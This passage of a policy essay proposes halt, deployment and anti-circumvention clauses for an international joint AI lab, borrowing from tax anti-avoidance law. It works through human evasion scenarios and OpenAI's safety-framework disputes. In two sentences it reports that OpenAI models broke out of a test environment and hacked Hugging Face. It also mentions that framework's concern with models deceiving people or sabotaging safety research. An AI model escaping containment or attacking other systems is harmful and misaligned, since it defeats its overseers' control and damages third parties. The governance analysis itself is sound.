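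Counting users works badly for internal use, because one engineer can run thousands of copies of a model. The limit on reliance works better. Under it, the lab has deployed a model if its staff put code the model wrote into the software that trains the model's successor without fully checking that code. This is stricter than current American law. Internal use can begin long before public release. According to Pistillo, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. The members could still approve internal coding in a single vote, with conditions, and leave public release for later.

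The test will sometimes be too strict. For example, a researcher who lets the model fill in one form on a real website has exceeded the last limit. An independent panel could allow small exceptions like this, but only in advance and only if it publishes them to the members.

### A pilot with 50,000 users

Suppose the bloc that holds 55% of the votes and wants the joint lab's new model in forty hospitals tries to avoid a deployment vote. It proposes a one-year "pilot" for 1,250 doctors and nurses at each hospital, 50,000 in all. The model would draft discharge letters, suggest drug doses and enter both into patients' records. The stated aim is to find out whether the model reduces serious errors in the letters.

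The pilot has fifty times the permitted number of users. The hospitals pay $20 per user per month, $1 million in total, while running the model costs the lab $400,000. The model can also change live patient records, which nobody set up for the test.

The lab says a doctor checks every letter. After the first week, its logs show that staff accept 90% of the letters unchanged, typically within eight seconds. Nobody can check a two-page letter that fast, so the hospitals are relying on the model. The pilot passes on reversibility because the lab keeps the weights and can switch off access within minutes. That is less reassuring if the hospitals dismiss the people who used to type the letters.

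The test also has far more users than its stated aim requires, at 50,000. If 4% of letters now contain a serious error and the lab hopes the model will cut that to 3%, it needs about 5,300 letters with the model and 5,300 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At ten letters a week each, 300 doctors would write both sets in under four weeks. The lab would need somewhat more doctors than that, because letters by the same person tend to contain similar errors.

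The pilot is therefore a deployment, and the bloc loses the vote. It then tries again in stages:

| Month | Name | New users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Usability study | 800 | 800 |
| March | Safety evaluation | 700 | 1,500 |
| May | Regional trial | 8,500 | 10,000 |
| July | Extended trial | 40,000 | 50,000 |

The important choices for an aggregation rule here are what to count and for how long. The agreement should count every person who has used any model in the same lineage during the past 12 months, whatever the lab calls each program and whatever its motives. The lab may then run the January study and admit 200 more people in March. The next person would be number 1,001, so the lab must stop there until two-thirds of the votes approve. Replacing the first group with a new one would not avoid the vote, because people who leave still count for 12 months. Renaming or updating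 the model would not avoid it either, if the model descends from the same parameters.

A vote to deploy a model should not cover every later expansion of that deployment. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House, has useful wording for this. It defines a "substantial modification" of a model as a significant change in how the developer deploys it, such as releasing weights or adding a feature, if the change calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples do not include growth in the number of users. Each deployment vote in the joint lab should therefore state the maximum number of users, the permitted tasks and the outside systems that the model may change. Exceeding any of these limits would require another two-thirds vote.

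### What a broad definition costs

If the agreement set the limit at ten users instead of 1,000, ordinary testing would need a two-thirds vote. Any bloc with more than a third of the votes could stop outsiders from looking for faults, perhaps to delay the model or embarrass the members who had paid for it. The lab would probably test less, or test only with its own staff, who know the model too well to use it as strangers would. It might also seek a vote only for one large release, which is more dangerous than several small ones.

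Even a limit of 1,000 users has a drawback, because rare faults take longer to find with fewer users. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, testers need about three times as many attempts as the average number between faults. If the model invents a dangerous dose in one letter out of 10,000, the lab needs about 30,000 letters, which 1,000 users can produce in three weeks. If it does so in one letter out of a million, the lab needs about three million letters, which would take the same users almost six years and the pilot's 50,000 users six weeks. The bloc could therefore make a respectable safety argument for its pilot, though it also had other reasons for wanting it.

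A compromise could follow device law, which lets a company study an unapproved device on patients under lighter conditions than it must meet to sell the device. The joint lab could allow larger tests by simple majority, with limits of six months and 15,000 people, if the independent panel confirms that the number of users suits the question being tested. The other four limits would still apply. In 20 weeks, such a test would produce three million letters that doctors had really checked.

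This would let a bloc with 55% give 15,000 people access to a model for five months against everyone else's wishes. The panel would have to be willing to refuse any test larger than its question required. Members who do not trust the panel to do so should keep the limit at 1,000 and accept discovering some rare faults only after deployment.

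## Certainty, proof and remedies

If an agreement limits a test to 1,000 users, the lab knows in advance what it may do. If the agreement says only that a test may be no larger than needed to answer its question, the lab learns whether it complied when somebody judges the test. Legal scholars call the first kind of limit a rule and the second a standard. A compute threshold is a rule, while "materially more capable" and "one of the main purposes" are standards.

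### What rules and standards cost

Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually take more effort to write than standards, because the legislature has to work out the answer beforehand, but less effort to use. Everyone who wants to obey a standard, and every judge who applies one, must work out the answer each time. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often in much the same form.

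Suppose a rule costs $200,000 to write and $1,000 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $50,000 to write and $11,000 to apply. The rule is cheaper if it will be applied to more than 15 cases. A lab might check hundreds of runs against a compute limit during a halt, so it makes sense to set that limit in advance. An unforeseen way of improving a model might come up only twice, so a standard would be cheaper there.

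This calculation treats the number of cases as fixed, but a mistake in a rule attracts people who want to exploit it. The American tax scholar David Weisbach used this point to argue that anti-avoidance standards can make a tax code simpler. If hardly anyone carries out an unusual transaction, legislators can misclassify it and lose little revenue. Once advisers start selling the transaction to clients, legislators have to write a special rule for it, and then another for the next variation. If an anti-avoidance standard lets judges override a simple rule when somebody exploits it, legislators can leave the rule simple.

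Rules for a halt could likewise define training in one sentence and use a standard to cover unusual training methods, instead of adding a paragraph for each. But drafters may keep adding paragraphs. Canada and the United Kingdom have general anti-avoidance clauses, and their tax codes are still very long.

### How precise rules become uncertain

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argues that rules make tax law certain only where the subject is simple and stable. Where it is complex or changing, people combine rules in ways nobody expected, officials respond with more rules, and the law becomes harder to predict. Picciotto (2004), in *Constructing Compliance*, quotes Braithwaite's term for this, "contrived complexity", and Picciotto's history of British company tax contains a good example.

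British courts treated a company as resident in the country where its directors made the main decisions. In 1906 this made De Beers resident in Britain, although its head office and mines were in South Africa, because its directors decided nearly all important business at meetings in London. But companies could use the same test to reduce their tax. By the 1970s a multinational could arrange for directors abroad to control a financing subsidiary, then deduct the interest it paid that subsidiary from its British profits. It was easy to tell where directors met, but this had become a poor guide to where a group did business.

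In *Making tax law more certain*, Braithwaite proposes making broad principles binding, including one against avoidance, and treating detailed rules as examples of how the principles apply. A principle overrides any rule that conflicts with it. He expects some judges to go back to favoring the rules, so he would have the legislature explain after each set of rules which principle those rules serve.

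There is little direct evidence for this theory. Pinder, in *The coherent principles approach to tax law design*, claims that a similar drafting method can make Australian tax law more certain, but he is explaining a policy the Australian government had already chosen. The accountants' association ACCA warns that principles can reduce certainty.

Picciotto supports Braithwaite's proposal but warns that people's understanding of a rule depends partly on what they think it ought to mean. In what he calls an unscientific survey, he asked roughly half a dozen colleagues at a tax research centre which expenses employees could deduct, and their answers differed significantly. Sir William Vestey, a meat importer who had moved his headquarters to Argentina in 1915 to escape British wartime taxes, may well have been sincere when he told a royal commission that he only wanted to be taxed like his foreign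 competitors.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so each company writes part of the law that binds it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework not to release a model rated "high" risk until it has put safeguards in place. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card describes the release as OpenAI's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity, though the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

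OpenAI applied safeguards against misuse. Its *Cyber Safety* page says it trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automatic monitors to send high-risk traffic to a weaker model. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework also required safeguards against harmful behavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place before the release.

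In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had complied because the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Its tests had found no such autonomy, but the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

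The allegation and OpenAI's answer are both on record, but they do not establish that OpenAI broke the law. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Still, OpenAI wrote the text that bound it, interpreted that text, and ran the tests on which its interpretation depended. It announced the interpretation at the same time as the release, too late for anyone to object beforehand.

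Similar disputes followed. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted Calvin and the Midas Project's founder as saying that a newer OpenAI model seemed to have reached the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level, at which development may continue only with further safeguards. By September the two sides disagreed about which document mattered. The Midas Project complained that the company had released three models without publishing risk levels required by a second document, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, OpenAI replied that it complied with the law and that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach.

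Courts often interpret an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer, because the insurer wrote it and could have been clearer. A halt rule could similarly require a lab to follow the stricter of two reasonable readings until it gets a ruling. In the Codex case, OpenAI would have had to add the safeguards or amend its framework before the release.

### Fair notice and crimes

Nobody should go to prison for choosing the wrong one of two reasonable readings of a rule. Sales (2025), a British judge, notes that legal certainty protects people from officials who act capriciously or abuse their power. Prebble and Prebble (2010), in *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance*, explain that the rule of law requires legislatures to define crimes precisely. They consider how far the same requirement applies to taxes, which also take people's property by force, and accept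 that some doubt is unavoidable because even very specific rules have borderline cases.

A halt can respect this principle without giving up standards. An inspector who thinks a new method breaks the standard can order the lab to stop using it, naming the method, the model and the computers. The lab has committed no offense before the order. If it then ignores the order, punishment is fair because the lab has broken a precise command that it had read. Courts do the same when they issue injunctions and punish disobedience as contempt.

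### When circumvention pays

A lab that weighs only gains and losses will avoid circumvention if:

p × q × F > G

G is the lab's gain, p is the chance that somebody detects the circumvention, q is the chance that the lab then loses the case, and F is everything it forfeits if it loses, including the gain. Suppose G is $100 million, F is $300 million, and p is one half.

| Test | Chance of losing the case | Expected loss | Smallest forfeit that deters |
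|---|---|---|---|
| Precise rule that covers the act | 80% | $120 million | $250 million |
| Vague standard | 30% | $45 million | $667 million |
| Vague standard with a presumption against the lab | 90% | $135 million | $222 million |

A vague test lowers q, because the authority has to prove that a lab's defensible reading is wrong. A presumption raises q by making the lab prove its case, but it also makes innocent labs more likely to lose. Suppose inspectors refer 100 runs to a court, and 20 of them are circumvention. If the court, applying the vague test, stops 30% of those 20 and 2.5% of the other 80, it stops six bad runs and two good ones. If the presumption raises these rates to 90% and 15%, the court stops 18 bad runs and 12 good ones. That rate of error may be acceptable if the lab only has to wait, but it would be far too high if engineers went to prison.

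Vagueness can also deter too much. A cautious lab that can't tell what a rule forbids may give up harmless work, while a bold one risks breaking it. The members would then lose useful research without stopping the lab they were worried about.

A penalty deters a purely calculating taxpayer only if the expected loss exceeds the gain, and this condition is hard to meet. Under the American economic substance statute, a taxpayer who loses over an undisclosed scheme forfeits 1.4 times the gain. Leaving aside interest and legal fees, the chance that the scheme is both detected and defeated must therefore be above 71% (1 ÷ 1.4).

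Penalties in AI law are smaller relative to the gains. Capital gives a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53, so a company that earns more than that by releasing a model early still comes out ahead if it is certain to be fined, unless damage to its reputation costs it the difference. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI under other laws in November 2026 because OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment in July and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The state wants $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), so a court would have to count 40,000 violations to reach $100 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices at issue, but losing the gain is not enough to deter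 a company that might not be caught.

For a joint lab, the gain from circumvention is mainly time. If circumvention would put a lab six months ahead, and the chance that it is both detected and defeated is 60%, the forfeit has to be worth more than ten months. Taking away the model accounts for six of those months, and the agreement could make up the rest by barring the lab from using its training chips for more than four months.

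Governments can also make avoidance schemes more likely to fail by promising to change the law. In December 2004 the British minister Dawn Primarolo warned that Parliament would block new schemes for avoiding tax on employees' pay, backdating the change to that day if necessary. Tax Research UK's *The only certainty we need in tax is that you'll be caught* (2011), a campaigner's blog post, approves of this because it made the schemes almost certain to fail. Anyone who bought a scheme afterwards had fair warning that it might fail. A halt could include a similar warning that rulings on new methods of getting around it will apply from the day of the vote, as long as those rulings only take away results and punish no one.

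### Ways to reduce the uncertainty

ACCA's advice is that if the law cannot be certain, its application must be. Tax authorities have several ways of doing this.

A safe harbor is a precise description of conduct to which the vague standard will not apply. For the joint lab, it might cover corrections to a model if all corrections within one lineage use less than 10^22 FLOP in total and no score on the sealed tests rises by more than one point. Engineers could then fix ordinary faults without consulting a lawyer. But people design their work to fit a safe harbor, much as Nvidia designed chips to fit the export limits, so it should exclude anything close to dangerous. In 2010 the US tax authority declined to publish a list of transactions that were safe from the economic substance doctrine because it was worried about committing itself.

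In an advance ruling, an authority decides how the rules apply to one case, based on the applicant's description of its plans. The ruling binds the authority if that description was complete and true. During a halt, a ruling should name the starting model, method, data, maximum computation and what will happen to the result, and should lapse if any of these changes. Secret rulings are dangerous. In 2014 journalists published hundreds of rulings that Luxembourg had given to multinational companies, many of which had used them to cut their taxes sharply. EU governments then agreed to share their cross-border rulings with one another. All members of the joint lab should see every ruling, with sensitive technical details removed if necessary.

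Compulsory disclosure covers people who would rather not ask for a ruling or check whether they fall within a safe harbor. Since 2004, promoters of British tax schemes have had to report any scheme with certain warning signs, called hallmarks, such as a fee linked to the tax saved or a wish to hide the scheme from the tax authority. The authority gives the scheme a number, which clients must put on their tax returns. Reporting a scheme is not an admission that it is abusive, and the number does not mean that the authority accepts it.

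Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2012 that promoters had disclosed over 2,000 tax avoidance schemes, including more than 100 in each of the previous four years. These disclosures let the tax authority learn about schemes long before it would have found them in tax returns. But it also had around 41,000 open cases involving marketed schemes, so it could not necessarily deal quickly with the avoidance it knew about. The number of new disclosures had fallen since the early years, which could mean that promoters were selling fewer schemes or reporting fewer of them.

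A 2018 EU directive applies the same idea to cross-border arrangements. Advisers and banks, or in some cases taxpayers, must report an arrangement that has a listed hallmark within 30 days, and the national tax authorities share the reports. Some hallmarks count only if a tax advantage was one of the arrangement's main expected benefits, which brings back part of the uncertainty that hallmarks are meant to remove.

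The hallmarks for a halt should be facts a computer log can show. The lab might have to report any run planned at more than 80% of a limit, any run started from a cancelled run's checkpoint, any work moved to a contractor after the vote, and any model kept after an evaluation.

A lower penalty for voluntary disclosure would not be enough. In the American tax rules, disclosing a scheme reduces what a taxpayer pays if caught from 1.4 to 1.2 times the gain. If disclosure makes detection certain, it saves the taxpayer money on average only if the chance of detection was already above 86% (1.2 ÷ 1.4). A halt therefore needs a separate penalty for failing to report, which applies even if the work turns out to be legal.

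The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. It makes sense to put it on the lab for facts that only the lab can document, such as why it kept a model. In Australia, when the tax commissioner finds avoidance or fraud, the taxpayer has to disprove it. Bruce (2023), in *The burden of proof in taxation disputes*, considers this a serious breach of procedural fairness and would require the commissioner to produce evidence for the finding or let judges examine it. Rules for a halt could require both. Inspectors would first have to show from logs that a run took place and had one of the hallmarks, and the lab would then have to prove that the run was allowed. A court should be able to review both steps.

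### Why a halt cannot wait for the final ruling

These devices all come from a field in which a late decision is still useful. If a company owes $100 million and a court takes eight years to confirm it, the government can collect about $148 million, including 5% annual interest. The delay deprives the government of the money for a while but does little other harm.

A training run leaves a capable model behind. A model with a trillion parameters of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which an ordinary 10-gigabit connection can copy in about 27 minutes. An order to delete it would have to reach every copy, as well as any model already trained on its outputs. A release may be just as permanent. California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face attack, which a judge cannot undo whichever side is right. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered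 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a judge to order the company to change its practices, while OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified.

The timing of the decision therefore matters much more than in tax. Waiting is worthwhile if:

r × L > (1 − r) × D

Here r is the chance that the planned activity breaks the rule, L is the harm if it goes ahead and does break the rule, and D is the cost of delaying a legal activity. At $2.50 per chip per hour, leaving 10,000 H100s idle for two weeks costs $8.4 million. If the harm is reversible and costs $20 million to put right, waiting makes sense only when the chance of a violation is above about 30%. If the harm is permanent and valued at $1 billion, a chance of 0.8% is enough. The $1 billion figure is a guess, but halving or doubling it would lead to a similar conclusion.

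The lab should therefore report a doubtful run before starting it, and include the code, data, planned computation and intended use of the result. Prior notice also makes enforcement easier. If the lab starts a reportable run without filing, the authority only has to prove that the lab did not file, not that the run was a circumvention, so the lab would almost certainly lose the case.

Notice achieves little if the lab can start anyway, so it should come with a standstill duty, which forbids the activity until the authority has answered or a short period has ended. EU merger law has such a duty, but in 2021 the American company Illumina bought Grail, a maker of cancer tests, while the European Commission was still examining the deal. The Commission ordered Illumina to keep the two businesses separate and in 2023 fined it €432 million, finding that it had weighed the likely fine against the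 fee it would owe if the deal failed. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had lacked jurisdiction over the merger, so the fine lapsed. A halt agreement should therefore say that the standstill applies even while the parties dispute whether the rule covers the activity.

A fourteen-day wait would be reasonable for most runs in a six-month halt, but not for an urgent repair. If a deployed model is giving patients dangerous advice, delay prolongs the harm to them. Small repairs within the safe harbor should start at once, and larger ones should get an answer within a day or two.

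Some disputes will begin only after training has started, because inspectors discover something or the model improves more than anyone expected. British tax law has a useful precedent. Since 2014 the tax authority has been able to make users of disclosed tax avoidance schemes pay the disputed tax up front, and it repays them if they win. Similarly, a lab should not hold a usable copy of a disputed model while the dispute continues.

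The training system could encrypt every checkpoint with a key divided between the lab and an outside custodian, so that neither can open the file alone. If the lab wins, the custodian releases its part. If the lab loses, the custodian destroys it, and every encrypted copy becomes useless wherever it is. This is much easier to check than a promise to delete files, but the chips must hold the parameters unencrypted during training, so the custodian would need to control those machines from the first day of a reportable run and also hold the model's outputs.

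Custody doesn't help once weights are public, so the lab should have to wait for a final decision before releasing them, even if that takes much longer than 14 days.

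## A combined clause tested on one case

The short set of rules below, written for the joint lab, combines the main techniques. It is an illustration, and a real agreement would need annexes to define terms such as lineage compute, the limits for a test and the sealed tests.

> 1. *Training limit.* During a halt, nobody may take a model's lineage compute above 10^25 FLOP, or start training planned to do so. A model already above this figure at the vote may receive up to 10^23 FLOP of corrections. All attempts count, including discarded ones, whoever makes them and whatever they call them.
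> 2. *Deployment.* A model developed from the lab's parameters is deployed when anyone supplies it for use outside the limits for a test. Every deployment, and every new version of a deployed model, needs two-thirds of the votes.
> 3. *Research exemption.* The technical panel may approve training beyond the limit to answer a stated safety question, if the type of model, the data and the computation fit that question. Such training may use no more than 10^24 FLOP in total per halt, and nobody may deploy the results.
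> 4. *Notice.* If an activity that clauses 1 to 3 do not mention raises a system's score on the sealed tests by more than five points, the panel may give notice that the halt covers it. The notice applies from the day it is given and lapses after 30 days unless the members extend it.
> 5. *Last resort.* Where clauses 1 to 4 do not apply, nobody may keep, use or transfer the result of an activity if one of its main purposes was to give the lab, a member or a company working for either (a) a materially more capable system than the best the recipient could use at the vote, or (b) data or software for building one later. This clause does not apply to approved research or to corrections within the allowance.
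> 6. *Responsibility.* Each member must prevent breaches by anyone or on any chips in its territory, and by any company it wholly or partly owns. A contractor that takes over work after the vote must report it 14 days before starting.

### Why the precise clauses come first

The panel applies the clauses in order and turns to an open one only if the precise ones do not settle the matter. A lab can check the training limit and most of the limits for a test from its own records before it acts. The notice clause requires a test result, and the last-resort clause also requires evidence of purpose, so both take longer and are harder to predict.

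The order also protects the lab from the panel, which could otherwise approve a research project and later take away its results because of their purpose. Staying below 10^25 FLOP does not protect the lab in this way, because a more efficient method could still produce the forbidden gain.

The consequences also differ. The members may punish a breach of the training limit or the deployment clause, but a notice can only stop an activity, and the last-resort clause can only take away its result.

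### Four runs of "robustness research"

On 15 January 2027, the joint lab saves a checkpoint of a model it is training. The training run has used 5 × 10^24 FLOP so far and is due to reach 3 × 10^25. On 1 March, when the run has used 7 × 10^24 FLOP, the members vote for a six-month halt and the lab stops training.

A contractor that worked on the model still has the January checkpoint. One member state owns 30% of the contractor. The contractor continues training from the checkpoint on 5,000 H100s, in four runs of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, each taking about 19 days. It records the runs as robustness research, the study of how well a model performs on unusual or hostile inputs.

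| Run | Start | Computation since the vote | Lineage compute at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness 1 | 15 March | 4 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Robustness 2 | 12 April | 8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Robustness 3 | 10 May | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Robustness 4 | 7 June | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

On 5 July the contractor offers the result to twelve ministries as a free "pilot" for 80 officials in each, and the ministries install copies on their own servers.

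Most existing texts would do little about this. Forethought's draft treaty requires members to get approval for training outside the project only above 10^27 FLOP, almost fifty times the final total here. California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A California State Assembly analysis of the vetoed SB 1047 gives a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning, nearly twice what the contractor added. The EU's AI Act would impose duties but not forbid the runs. Under its guidelines, the European Commission would also have to decide whether the lab or the contractor had modified the model, which may depend on who controls the weights. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid all four runs, because each is four times its limit of 10^24 FLOP.

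### What each clause catches

The second run breaks the training limit on its fifth day, when the lineage compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors have to prove that the contractor started from the January checkpoint and show how much computation it used. They can compare the file it loaded with the lab's copy and read the amount of computation from the chip logs. They don't have to show that the four runs were one project, that the contractor was acting for the member state, or that "robustness" was a pretence. A 30% stake would be too small to link the contractor to its owner under the US Treasury's 50% rule, but the training limit does not depend on ownership.

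The first run ended at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so it broke the limit only if the contractor had already planned the later runs. An order for eleven weeks of computing time, placed in March, would be good evidence of a plan. Without such evidence, inspectors can still rely on the reporting duty, since the contractor took over the lab's work after the vote and told nobody.

The contractor could have stayed within the limit by making four copies of the January checkpoint and training each on a different subject, such as legal questions or budgets, with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Each copy would end at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Merging their parameters would produce an illegal model at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the contractor could keep the copies separate and send each question to the most suitable one.

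The contractor would probably claim the research exemption for its four runs, but it lacks the panel approval that the exemption requires. Its runs also used sixteen times as much computation as the exemption allows for all projects together, and nobody may deploy an exempt model. Because of these checks, the inspectors don't have to decide whether the model became more robust, which it may well have done. The European Commission similarly does not let a provider take a model out of the AI Act's higher-risk class by pointing to safety measures, and the provider's duties continue while it contests the classification. A contractor that asked for approval first could still gain some capability from a study of up to 10^24 FLOP if the panel misjudged the question.

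The pilot stays within two of the limits for a test, since it has 960 users and is free. But the ministries hold the weights, so the contractor cannot end their access, which alone makes the pilot a deployment. Inspectors have to prove that the ministries received copies and that the model descends from the lab's parameters.

The deployment clause would matter most if the contractor had stopped after its first run. Its model might then have been legal, but the ministries could not have received copies without a two-thirds vote. The contractor could still have run the model on its own computers and let the same 960 officials try it, as long as they fully checked its work and connected it only to systems set up for the test. It could also have trained a new model from scratch on the old one's outputs. Because that model would inherit no parameters, the clause as written would not cover it.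 The drafters should extend the clause to cover models trained mainly on the lab's outputs.

The notice clause is the one that fits the four separate copies. Suppose the best single copy scores 53% on the sealed tests, and all four together score 61%. The panel can then give notice that the halt covers combining models in this way. It needs the test results to do so, but no evidence of motive. If it gives notice on 12 July, the contractor must stop combining the copies that day. But the notice does not apply to the earlier training, so the contractor would keep the four models and could combine them again after the halt.

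That leaves the last-resort clause, which in the combined text compares the new system with the best one its recipient could use at the vote. The general clause drafted earlier for the joint lab would fail here, because it covers only attempts to give the lab something better than its own best system. The contractor was supplying ministries, and the lab might already have a much larger model that beats all four copies. If the ministries' best system scored 50%, the four copies improve on it by eleven points, well above a margin of five. The panel must also show that this gain was one of the contractor's main purposes, and the offer to the ministries is good evidence that it was. The panel could then order the contractor and the ministries to delete the copies or hand them to a custodian.

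The last-resort clause does not help if the ministries could already rent a better model. Running a model on their own servers would still give them independence, because no other member could switch it off. A government might want that more than a higher test score, and only the deployment clause prevents it.

None of the clauses covers a company that is based outside the member states, has no member among its owners, and trains a stolen checkpoint on chips in its own country. But members should not be able to escape the rules by dividing the work among themselves. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Their draft makes each country responsible for its part in banned research, and the responsibility clause extends this to training and deployment.

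### Three innocent activities

In May, somebody discovers that certain prompts make the lab's deployed model reveal other users' passwords. Attackers can easily rephrase the prompts, so a filter doesn't work, and the lab has to retrain the model on examples of the attack. The retraining takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about a day and a half on 1,000 H100s, and the training limit allows it as a correction.

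The deployment clause, however, requires a two-thirds vote for every new version, so members with just over a third of the votes could keep the faulty model in use or demand something in return for their consent. The clause should therefore exempt a version that replaces the old one for the same users and tasks, if it scores no more than one point higher on the sealed tests. Each new version should always be compared with the one the members approved. Otherwise, the lab could raise the score by twenty points without a vote by releasing twenty patches that each add one point.

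Meanwhile, a team at the lab is studying how models store facts. This is interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behavior by examining how it works inside. The team trains 200 small models with 10^21 FLOP each. None of these models descends from another, so the training limit applies to each one separately. Scher and colleagues would not monitor such runs either, because their oversight threshold is ten times higher, and they say models trained at that threshold have appeared innocuous so far.

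The last-resort clause could still cause trouble, because it includes "data or software for building one later". The team writes a program that shows which parts of a model do useful work. Engineers could use it to design a more capable model, and the team said so when it applied for funding. A member that wanted to slow the lab down could use that statement to have the program taken away. The clause should cover data and software only if somebody made them for a particular model that the training limit forbids. That would still stop the lab from preparing a reward model for its next flagship, but it would allow some generally useful tools.

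The lab is also training a small model that should take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which the limit allows. When it reaches 6 × 10^24, a storage failure destroys every checkpoint saved after 2 × 10^24, and the lab would have to repeat the lost work. The chips would then perform 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in all, though only 9 × 10^24 would shape the final parameters. Because the training limit counts discarded attempts, the lab could not finish the model.

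The European Commission's guidelines do not mention hardware failures, and their closest examples support opposite conclusions. Developers may leave out the compute used to recalculate intermediate results to save memory, but they must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data that they discard.

A halt's training limit should count discarded attempts, because a lab could otherwise train a model five times and keep the best version. The limit should exclude computation lost to a failure only if the machines recorded the failure at the time and the lab restarts from the last surviving checkpoint with the same data and settings. If the lab improves its data before restarting, it has made a second attempt, and both count. Both should also count if the lost checkpoints turn up later.

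### How the voting rule changes the draft

These definitions also affect how much power each group of members has, because a simple majority can stop anything a halt covers, and just over a third of the votes can block anything that counts as a deployment.

If a halt under Forethought's draft treaty covered the use of existing models as well as training, the United States, with 52% of the votes, could switch off a model that two-thirds of the votes had approved and that other members relied on. A halt limited to training would leave that model running.

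A broad definition of deployment has the opposite effect. Suppose the lab produces two new models and 24 updates a year. If updates count as deployments, there are 26 votes a year instead of two. A group with 34% may not object to most of the updates, but it can trade its support in each vote for something else it wants.

The details of the voting rule can change this balance. In his summary of the proposal, MacAskill also requires at least two-thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision, a condition missing from his treaty text. With nine founders, any four could then block a deployment. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15% equally, four of them would hold only 7.5% of the votes. Under that rule, it would be reckless to count a security patch as a deployment, because those four could block it.

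Without that condition, the United States might not need anyone's consent. Its 52% is 14.7 points short of two-thirds only if the total includes every share, even unsold shares and those held by companies, which have no vote. If the total excluded the 23% reserved for later investors, the United States would hold 67.5% and could halt and deploy alone. The definitions would then do little to protect the other members.

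| Votes needed | Best definition of a halt | Best definition of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority to halt, two-thirds to deploy | Training only, apart from temporary notices | New models and new kinds of use, but not small updates |
| Two-thirds for both | Broader, and can include some uses of existing models | New models and new kinds of use, but not small updates |
| Simple majority for both | Training only, apart from temporary notices | Broader, including large updates and internal use |
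| One-third to halt, two-thirds to deploy | A short list of large runs, for a few weeks at a time | New models and new kinds of use, but not small updates |

If a halt takes two-thirds of the votes, a bloc with 55% cannot use a broad definition against everyone else. The members may also be unable to gather the votes to close a gap in the definition during the halt, which is another reason to draft it broadly from the start. If a third of the votes can impose a halt, almost any dissatisfied group can do so, and the definition has to be narrower to limit the damage.

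Voting rules also have to cover changes to the definitions. If a simple majority could broaden the definition of a halt or narrow that of deployment, a bloc with 55% of the votes could give itself powers that the agreement reserves for two-thirds. Both changes should therefore need a two-thirds vote, and so should extending a notice beyond 30 days, because a notice broadens the halt. The panel could still respond to a new method at once, but a simple majority could not make that response permanent.
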